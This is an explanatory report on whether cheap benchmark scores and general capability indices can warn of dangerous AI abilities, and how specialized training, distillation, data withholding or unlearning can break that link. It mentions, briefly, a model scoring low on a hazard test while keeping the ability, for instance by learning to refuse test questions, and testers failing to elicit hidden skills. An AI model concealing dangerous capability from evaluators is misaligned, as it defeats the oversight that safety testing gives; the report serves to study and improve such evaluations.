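# When specialized training, distillation or unlearning breaks the correlation between AI capability indicators

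## Capability indicators and the warnings built on them

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff try to find out whether the model could do serious harm, such as by breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Outside testers and government institutes sometimes do the same. Direct tests are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical to run. So testers also watch scores on inexpensive exams in mathematics, programming or general science, and run the expensive tests when those scores rise.

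Models that do well on one test have tended to do well on most others, including tests of dangerous abilities, and the practice depends on this pattern. But developers can train a model in ways that raise or lower one ability and leave the rest roughly unchanged. After such training, a score on an easy-to-run test may no longer be good evidence about the dangerous ability.

### What a direct test costs

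*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI models help beginners in the laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance in a program of 39 four-hour sessions. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had picked these models by their scores on biology benchmarks, so even this trial depended partly on benchmarks. The paper came out in February 2026, about half a year after the last session. Testers seldom have that long before a release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of them now get days with a new model instead of weeks.

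In computer security, a program can do most of the testing, which is faster but still takes a lot of computation. In *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved about 8% of the security tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Every model with fewer than 30 million tokens failed one simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A tester who set a lower token limit would have recorded a failure and might have drawn the wrong conclusion. AISI is now developing ways to forecast the results of these large runs from smaller ones.

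*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks at about $40,000. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that a harder security benchmark would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

More money would not make it possible to run the most important test, which is to watch whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a model's help. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point this out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's methods. Testers can instead check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on related laboratory work. The paper calls such substitutes proxy tasks.

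Developers therefore test models in two stages. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model in scope and adds slower studies where it wants more evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary coding and security scores and experts' assessments that it could not rule out its highest danger level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organizations.

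### Five invented models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A score becomes a capability indicator when someone treats it as evidence about a model's ability, either the one tested or a different one. A general capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A hazard score is a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack).

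The numbers below are invented. The index here is simply the average of two exams, where a real one would draw on many more.

| Model | Knowledge exam | Mathematics exam | General capability index | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 42 | 18 | 30 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 16 |
| D | 58 | 42 | 50 | 19 |
| E | 66 | 54 | 60 | 27 |

Every model with a higher index also has a higher hazard score. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, where one column falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where they have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise together in a straight line. For the last two columns it is 0.99. This is a correlation across models, so each row is one observation, and a sixth row could change the result considerably.

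The best-fitting line gives a prediction for any index value:

predicted hazard score = 0.55 × index − 7

For model D, the line predicts a score of 20.5, and the actual score is 19. The residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted score, is therefore −1.5. None of the five models has a residual larger than 1.5 in either direction.

Suppose the developer decides that a model with a hazard score of 40 needs extra safeguards. The line reaches 40 at an index of about 85. To leave a margin, the developer runs the costly hazard test only on models with an index of 70 or more. The rule is safe for models like these five, and it saves money. But the correlation of 0.99 describes only these five models and doesn't explain the pattern (the usual explanation is a shared factor behind many scores), so it can't by itself guarantee anything about a sixth model.

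### Necessary components and correlated indicators

Shah and colleagues look for proxy tasks that are "closely correlated with capabilities necessary for causing severe harm". That phrase includes both correlation and necessity, which support different inferences.

A necessary-component test measures a skill that the dangerous activity requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a proposal for standard safety metrics, calls these "but for" skills. For example, a model acting alone that cannot operate a computer cannot break into a company's network, however well it does on other tests. Failing the test therefore rules out the harm. Passing is much less conclusive, because the activity requires other skills too.

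A correlated indicator is a score that has moved with a hazard score across past models but need not measure part of the dangerous ability. The mathematics exam in the table is an example. Breaking into a network rarely involves competition problems, yet the models that solved more of them also had higher hazard scores. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses such scores in its template *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The template is for developers whose models lag behind the leading ones, and its example thresholds include benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A developer whose model reaches any threshold moves on to fuller testing. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) makes a related complaint about companies' own policies, that their thresholds mark levels of capability and need not have a causal link to the harm.

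Many real tests fall somewhere in between. METR's template also suggests multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as an early sign of danger in biology. Laboratory work surely requires some understanding of protocols, but not the ability to pick the right answer from a list, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of a standard for how closely an indicator should track what it stands for. Before researchers extend findings from a proxy task to dissimilar tasks, the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, using data that played no part in fitting the prediction. This standard is modest, since it allows nearly three quarters of the variation to go unexplained. The extension to dissimilar tasks is also the step that matters for a weapon, because nobody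 will build one as a test.

Necessity is easier to assert than to establish. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists it among the assumptions that need an explicit defense. If a supposed prerequisite is not necessary, perhaps because a human accomplice or a software tool can supply the missing skill, a developer can build a dangerous model without seeing the sign it was waiting for. Testers may also fail to draw out a skill that the model has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), also by Barnett and Thiergart, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark, but 71% at the first attempt when given better supporting software. For this reason METR wants developers to show that a model still fails a prerequisite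 task after a determined effort to make it succeed, including fine-tuning.

Even when a component ability is a true prerequisite for a dangerous one, testing for it may give no advance warning. A single improvement in training could produce both abilities in the same model, which, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, would leave no time to prepare between them. The component test would still detect the problem in that model, but it would not have done so a generation earlier.

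### Changing one ability on purpose

A model's training recipe is the data, tasks, objectives and order of stages that its developer uses to train it. The first stage is normally pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. Because these examples cover so many subjects, a larger or longer run tends to improve many abilities at once.

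Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection of examples that the developer has chosen for a purpose. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and is rewarded for good ones, which strengthens the tendencies behind them and weakens those behind bad ones. This method suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding, so a developer can train one such skill intensively. Either method counts as specialized training when the developer aims it at a single domain or kind of task.

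Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger and usually larger model, the teacher. It often costs a small fraction of what training a comparable model by other means would. What the student learns depends partly on which of the teacher's outputs the developer collects.

Developers can also try to limit an ability by withholding, which means keeping hazardous documents or tasks out of training from the start. Doing this thoroughly requires sorting all the training data into harmless and harmful, which Shah and colleagues expect to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate.

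Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. By the strictest standard, it succeeds only if restoring the ability is about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. When Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers still disagreed about whether any method truly removes the knowledge. A common test is to train the model a little further and see whether it recovers what it lost, which is called relearning.

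### Decoupling

Any of these methods can cause decoupling, where training changes one ability without producing the change in another that would be expected from past models. Decoupling can go in two directions, and two more hypothetical models illustrate how each affects the developer's rule.

Model F is model E after further training on security exercises. Its index is still 60, but its hazard score has risen from 27 to 44. The line predicts 26, so the residual is +18. The result is a missed warning. Because the index is below 70, the developer skips the hazard test and releases a model whose hazard score is above the danger threshold of 40.

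Model G comes from a larger pretraining run from which the developer withheld material on attacking software. Its index is 80 and its hazard score is 12, well below the 37 that the line predicts. The developer runs the expensive test and finds little, so this is a false alarm. It uses up time and money, and perhaps some patience. A team that has been through several false alarms will be tempted to raise the trigger, which makes a miss more likely.

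A more important difference between the two errors is that people discover a false alarm when the full test shows a low hazard score, but a missed warning goes undetected because nobody runs that test under the rule. Without an actual hazard score, nobody can calculate model F's residual either.

One response is to consider how a model was trained as well as how it scored. Under METR's template, special training on biology or chemistry data is enough to trigger fuller testing, however low the benchmark scores. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a model that the company fine-tunes or distills from one it has already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Whether model F needed such measures would then depend on whether somebody had such a reason before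 running the test.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says it is unclear whether early-warning abilities will always precede and predict the dangerous ones, and calls the area underdeveloped. The evidence for correlated indicators always comes from existing models, but the decision concerns a model that may be trained differently, so it is unclear when a correlation seen in past models will hold for the next one.

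## Why benchmark scores rise together

The five invented models in the first section improved on both exams at once, and real models do nearly the same. For each pair of benchmarks, the research organization Epoch AI ranked the models tested on both and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, which left 17 by one of its counts and 15 by another. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73.

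Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. (Epoch's methods note swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a coding test ranks models in much the same order as a mathematics test does. Some correlations may be based on only five models, so the median is more reliable than any single correlation.

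In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, to explain this. Most of the statistics in this section come from the research that followed. Krakauer (2026) remarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the debate about general intelligence in AI has mostly not referred to that research.

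### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea fits in one line:

score of model i on test j = intercept of j + (loading of j × general ability of i) + specific ability of i on j + noise

General ability is one number per model, the same for every test. The loading is how much a test's score rises with each unit of general ability, and the intercept is the score at a general ability of zero. Specific ability is whatever a model can do on one test beyond what its general ability predicts. Noise is the part of a score that changes by chance each time testers run the same test. Specific ability stays the same across runs, but testers can't tell from a single score how much of it comes from specific ability and how much from noise.

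Suppose general ability and every test's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and each test's specific abilities and noise are uncorrelated with general ability and with those of other tests. Then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, close to Epoch's median. General ability accounts for a share of each test's variation equal to the square of its loading, here 81% and 64%. Even with a correlation of 0.72, specific abilities and noise account for the remaining 19% and 36%.

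A residual combines specific ability and noise. Model F's security training gave it a large specific ability on one test. The 0.99 correlation in the first section reflected only how little specific abilities varied among the five earlier models.

### Principal component analysis

Nobody can observe general ability directly, so researchers estimate it from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The most common method is principal component analysis:

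1. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
2. Give each benchmark a weight, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1, and add up each model's weighted scores.
3. Choose the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible across models. The result is the first component, and each model's sum is its one number.
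4. Repeat the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the first. This gives the second component, and so on.

Researchers usually report the share of total variation that the first component captures. This share mostly restates the average correlation. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. For 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79, that comes to 81%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79 and found that the first component captured 79% of the variation.

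In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* the share is lower, at about half. That analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. Its benchmarks are more varied than Zhu's. They include tests of video understanding and computer use, while Zhu's main set has no tests with images. The first component's largest weights are all positive and between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average.

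The second component is much smaller. Its weights are positive for agentic tests, in which a model uses software to work through a task with many steps (0.42 for The Agent Company, 0.37 for OSUniverse and 0.35 for OSWorld). They are negative for tests of video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's. The component got its name because a colleague of the analyst looked at the weights and said "it's Claude".

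This component may be noise, because it was only borderline larger than the components Epoch found in random tables of the same shape. But the pattern fits outsiders' understanding that Anthropic's priorities leaned toward coding agents at the time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best on a nearly complete table, and real tables are full of gaps. Developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model gets almost everything right, and early models would score zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a general capability index that copes with this by using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

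expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its index value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Above that point the score climbs toward 100%, and below it the score falls toward 0%, along an S-shaped curve. The slope determines how steep the curve is. Epoch's example is a pair of benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

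| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the expected scores match the actual ones. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, but we can still place them on the same scale because models from the years between took both kinds, and we can use their scores to estimate how much harder the hard tests are.

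The capability and difficulty numbers have no natural unit. Adding 10 to all of them would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for every other model instead of a single best guess. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

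Rearranged, the formula is the one-factor model applied to the log-odds of a score (the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%). The slope is the loading, and the intercept is minus the slope times the difficulty. The formula has no term for specific ability, so if a developer trains a model hard on one kind of task, fitting the formula can only raise the model's estimated capability a little for all tasks and leave the rest of the gain in the residuals. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain.

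*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one number per model accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This index also predicted METR's time horizon, which was not among its inputs and measures the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a well-known science exam, and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The index's advantage is expected under the one-factor model, because averaging over many tests cancels out much of the specific ability and noise in each.

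Some residuals differed by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored above their predicted results and several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies were training for different things.

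The choice of benchmarks also limits what a general index can show about dangerous abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch had to add 34 to make a separate cyber version. Anyone who uses the general index as a warning of cyber risk is therefore relying almost entirely on the correlation between cybersecurity skill and the other abilities it measures.

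### From exams to agents

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known attempt to forecast a complicated ability from simple tests. Earlier scaling laws related a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it, but each law held for only one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. To find a law that held across families, the three researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

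Under this law, each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation within a model family, and families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. The log-odds of success on a complicated task are a weighted sum of the three components, with the same weights for every family. A researcher can therefore estimate the weights from weak models and use them to forecast how strong models will perform.

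Ruan and colleagues tried this on two collections of agentic tasks. They set aside the top tenth of the models, fitted the weights on the rest, and accurately predicted the missing scores, even though the strongest model used for fitting was more than 10 percentage points behind. The programming test had a large weight in both cases. The result was impressive for its time, but the top tenth included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other. Three correct predictions can't show whether the same weights would fit a model that its developer had trained intensively on agentic work.

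Zhu offers a larger and more recent check, using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 96 entries scored on all 12 benchmarks. (An entry is a model at one effort setting, so some are near-duplicates.) Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or involve using tools over many steps. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks, and a plain average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Release date and scale alone accounted for 46%. Replacing the average with three factors raised the 77% to 81% with the best-fitting methods, which were linear. With decision-tree methods, which fitted worse, the average did better than the three factors.

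So a simple index still predicted agentic scores fairly well in mid-2026. But the 11 predictors included the other three work-like tests, which made the task easier than Ruan's. Zhu notes that leaving out all four work-like tests at once would have been a stricter test.

### Size and date

Larger models and newer models tend to do better on everything, so two tests with nothing else in common would still correlate across a sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones. Epoch's correlation data have this weakness because the models with a METR time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. The correlation tends to shrink when the models in a sample are closer in size and age.

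Three studies estimated how strongly benchmark scores still correlate after removing the influence of model size or release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models and 19 short reasoning tests. Kearns predicted each test's score from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), then correlated the residuals across tests. Zhu and Krakauer did much the same with release dates.

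| Study | Sample | Influence removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tests | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | 96 entries, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |

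In each case the pattern weakens by roughly a seventh to a quarter. Zhu's estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the drop of −5 to +33 percentage points. Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but size accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor, and an average correlation of 0.48 is still considerable. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, so some of the remaining correlation could still be an effect of scale.

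Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the general factor is now splitting into several factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reported three factors in early models: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such differences mainly to changes in which models existed and to narrow selections of benchmarks.

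Krakauer argues that the first component's share of the variance in benchmark scores rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next half-year, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is far too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share never fell below 90%.

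He also reports that after he subtracted the first component from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between them became negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialization underneath the general factor. Specialization may explain some of the result, but subtracting something close to an average makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if the specific abilities are unrelated.

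*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better sign that abilities can move separately. For six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimated how high a score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, drawing the boundary so that 98% of models fell below it. They then checked whether the boundary from one period still held for models released in the next. It held to within about 2 percentage points on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science and reasoning. On difficult mathematics problems the boundary kept rising, so developers were getting higher mathematics scores from the same pretraining computation without a matching gain on the other four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training recipe could raise any of the boundaries.

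### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

The one-factor model describes the pattern but not its cause. Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models can have many distinct abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores would then rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers have the money to work on everything at once.

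Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text were beating specialized systems at many language tasks.

Psychologists have argued for a century about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. In sampling theory, tests correlate because each draws on many small skills and the sets overlap. In mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the underlying disagreement as whether the general factor is a cause of test performance or merely a consequence of it, a summary like a price index. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, it is difficult to choose between the explanations, and all of them may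 play a part. Overlapping skills seem an especially plausible explanation for AI, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to read instructions and keep track of several steps.

These explanations predict different results when a developer stops working on one skill. Model E from the first section has an index of 60 and a hazard score of 27. Its developer might build a successor with an index of 80 and do no work on security. In a deep world, the successor's hazard score would rise along the line to about 37. In a contingent world, it would stay at 27, which leaves a residual of −10. If the skills overlap, it would be somewhere between 27 and 37, because the successor is better at the parts of security work that other tasks also need.

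This depends on how the successor improved. If it improved because of a larger pretraining run on broad web text, that text probably included material on security, which could raise the hazard score even though nobody intended it. There would be less reason to expect a rise if the improvement came from extra practice on other subjects. A developer "not working on" a skill may have no plans for it or may have no material on it in the training data, and the two may lead to different scores.

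A table of benchmark scores can't show whether the scores rise together because of a general ability or because of developers' budgets. If abilities were entirely separate but every developer spread its budget over them in the same proportions, each score would depend on the size of the budget. Budget would replace general ability in the one-factor model, and the correlations, first component and index would all be the same. Removing the effect of release date doesn't help much, since two companies can release models on the same day after spending very different amounts. It would also remove part of any real general ability that grows over time. For this kind of reason, Kearns makes no causal claim, and Zhu says that a leaderboard cannot supply the comparison needed.

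The limited evidence weakly favors the contingent explanation. Epoch takes the Claude component as a small hint, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Heavy spending on training environments for particular industries is a better hint, because developers would have less reason to pay for these if general improvement were enough. Such training may still improve other skills as well. The mathematics boundary in Zhang and Jin's data counts against a purely deep explanation, but the data don't show which change in training moved the boundary.

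Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that no developer could have prepared for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmarks. A developer could learn more by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practices a chosen skill, and then testing both on everything else.

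## How a change in training breaks a correlation

Training two copies of a model differently is an intervention, because someone deliberately changes a cause and observes the effect. A table of released models shows only which scores went together under the training recipes that developers happened to use, so a correlation from the table is a good guide to the next model only if that model comes from a similar mix of recipes.

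*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a simple example of the difference between using length to predict an answer's quality and rewarding length in training. Suppose informative answers from a chatbot tend to be both longer and better. Someone who guesses an answer's quality from its length will often be right. But a developer who rewards length will get longer answers that are no better, because length itself doesn't improve an answer.

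There is some direct evidence that changes in scores do not correlate in the same way as the scores themselves. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models further on legal or medical data and compared each with its earlier version. One 80-billion-parameter model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. Across most pairs of abilities, the changes correlated only weakly. This may be partly because the study includes habits such as verbosity, which have no obvious link to general ability. Small changes are also harder to tell from noise than the large gaps between different models.

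### A worked example

Let G be a model's general capability index and H its hazard score. Rescale both so that past models have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. The one-factor model then becomes:

H = 0.9 × G + residual

The residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.436. If it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the danger threshold is H = 2, a model with G = 1 has about a 0.6% chance of crossing the threshold. Its expected hazard score is 0.9, so its residual would have to exceed 1.1, which is about 2.5 standard deviations. With a chance that low, a developer might reasonably skip the hazard test.

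Now the developer gives this model specialized training that adds 1 to H and nothing to G. The expected hazard score is 1.9, so a residual of 0.1 is enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of crossing it is about 41%. Because the index has not changed, the developer skips the test again, although the risk is now roughly 70 times what it was before.

In this example, the training shifts one specific ability by the same amount whatever the model's general ability is. Training can also change the loading, which is how much of each general improvement carries over to the dangerous ability. A developer might add security exercises in proportion to the size of each new training run. The table shows the chance that H exceeds 2 if doing so raises the loading from 0.9 to 1.3.

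| General capability index | Past recipes | Shift of +1 in H | Loading of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 0.0002% | 1% | 0.0002% |
| G = 1 | 0.6% | 41% | 5% |
| G = 2 | 32% | 97% | 92% |

A changed loading makes no difference in an average model (G = 0), so a developer who tried the new recipe on one would find nothing unusual. The gap appears only as models improve. A shift, by contrast, would be visible in a small trial model if someone ran the hazard test on it.

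A benchmark score can also change when the ability it is meant to measure does not. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined what happens when developers use their knowledge of a benchmark's tasks in training. This differs from leaking the actual test questions, and the researchers don't consider it malpractice. On MMLU, another knowledge exam, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of pretraining computation. Once the researchers adjusted for training on the task, old and new models followed the same scaling law, so much of the apparent progress in using computation had come from that training.

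If such preparation raises a model's index from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else, the developer's line predicts a hazard score of 1.8 instead of 0.9, which produces a false alarm. It is worse if the hazard score falls while the ability stays, perhaps because the model has learned to refuse the kind of question the test contains. The tester would then find a negative residual, just as if the developer had removed the ability.

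### What the pooled correlation hides

Specialized training weakens the correlation across models only slightly, and not always. If a random half of all models get the shift of +1, the variance of H rises from 1 to 1.25, and the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.9 / √1.25, or about 0.80, which is still higher than the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks.

| Share of models with the shift | Correlation of G and H | Chance that a random model with G = 1 exceeds H = 2 |
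|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.88 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 21% |
| all | 0.90 | 41% |

Once every model has had the training, the correlation returns to 0.90, because adding the same amount to every hazard score doesn't change the correlation. Someone tracking only the correlation would see it fall and then recover, even though the risk kept rising throughout.

Assuming that a random half of the models gets the shift also probably overstates how much the correlation weakens, because the developers with the best models are often the ones with the money for specialized training. If the half with the higher index gets the shift instead, the correlation rises to about 0.93.

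Training recipes differ between companies, and the differences change over time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) took each developer's highest-rated model in each period, removed its overall performance, and compared the remaining strengths and weaknesses across task categories. Two developers' profiles were about as similar as expected by chance, and some developers kept the same advantages for a long time. The profiles became more uneven at first, then less uneven. A correlation calculated over several years therefore averages over a changing mix of recipes, and developers' current recipes may be only a small part of that mix.

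### Range restriction

A low correlation can be misleading too. Leading models tend to have similar general capability. Suppose that the standard deviation of G among them is 0.3 instead of 1, and that all of them come from the old recipes, with the same line and the same residuals. The correlation in this group is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / √(0.9² × 0.3² + 0.436²) = 0.53

Frontier models differ less in general ability than models in a wider sample, so more of the variation in their hazard scores comes from residuals, the part that general ability doesn't predict. This effect, called range restriction, can lower the correlation between general ability and hazard scores even when training hasn't changed. A low correlation among frontier models is therefore not by itself evidence of decoupling.

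Psychologists noticed this problem long ago in entrance exams. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it. An exam can separate strong applicants from weak ones very well and still rank the strong ones poorly.

A standard formula, attributed to Thorndike, works back from the restricted correlation to the unrestricted one. In the version in R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, r is the correlation in the narrow group, and S and s are the standard deviations of the index in the full and narrow groups:

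R = (r × S / s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S² / s²)

With r = 0.53 and S / s = 1 / 0.3, this gives 0.90 again. The correction requires that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and that the group was chosen by the index alone (Gross and Fleischman, *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*).

That last condition fails if, say, people mostly publish alarmingly high hazard scores. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) gives an example in which only the upper half of the outcome scores remains. The correlation shrinks, and the fitted line becomes flatter and has a higher intercept. Choosing models by their index doesn't distort the line this way, so comparing lines is usually safer than comparing correlations.

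Small samples make the problem worse. If the true correlation is 0.53, about 95% of random samples of 15 models will have a correlation between 0.02 and 0.82. Giving a random half of the frontier models the shift of +1 would lower the true correlation to 0.38, which is well within that range, so it would be hard to tell the two situations apart with 15 models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its own ranking of five models with their rankings on other tests. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.60 with LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The paper rightly presents these numbers as descriptions of the five models, not as significant findings.

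Noise also lowers the correlation more in a narrow group. *Measured or Real?* (2026) points out that measurements on trained models vary with the random seed used in training and with the wording of prompts. If such noise added an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the index, the correlation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88 across all past models, but from 0.53 to 0.44 among the near-equal models.

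Real benchmarks can have a narrow range too. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, includes only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for rankings to differ.

Restricting the range of general ability can shrink a positive correlation toward zero, but it can't make the correlation negative under the one-factor model. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a correlation of about +0.5 between scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. In a subset of 188 models that overrepresented well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64.

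Model size can't be the main reason for the reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute it largely to a different mix of sizes. After they removed the influence of size, the correlations were still +0.32 and −0.63. Developers may have trained some models for mathematics at the expense of other reasoning. Models may also become well known by being very good at something, and choosing models that are strong in either of two skills can produce a negative correlation even if no developer traded one for the other.

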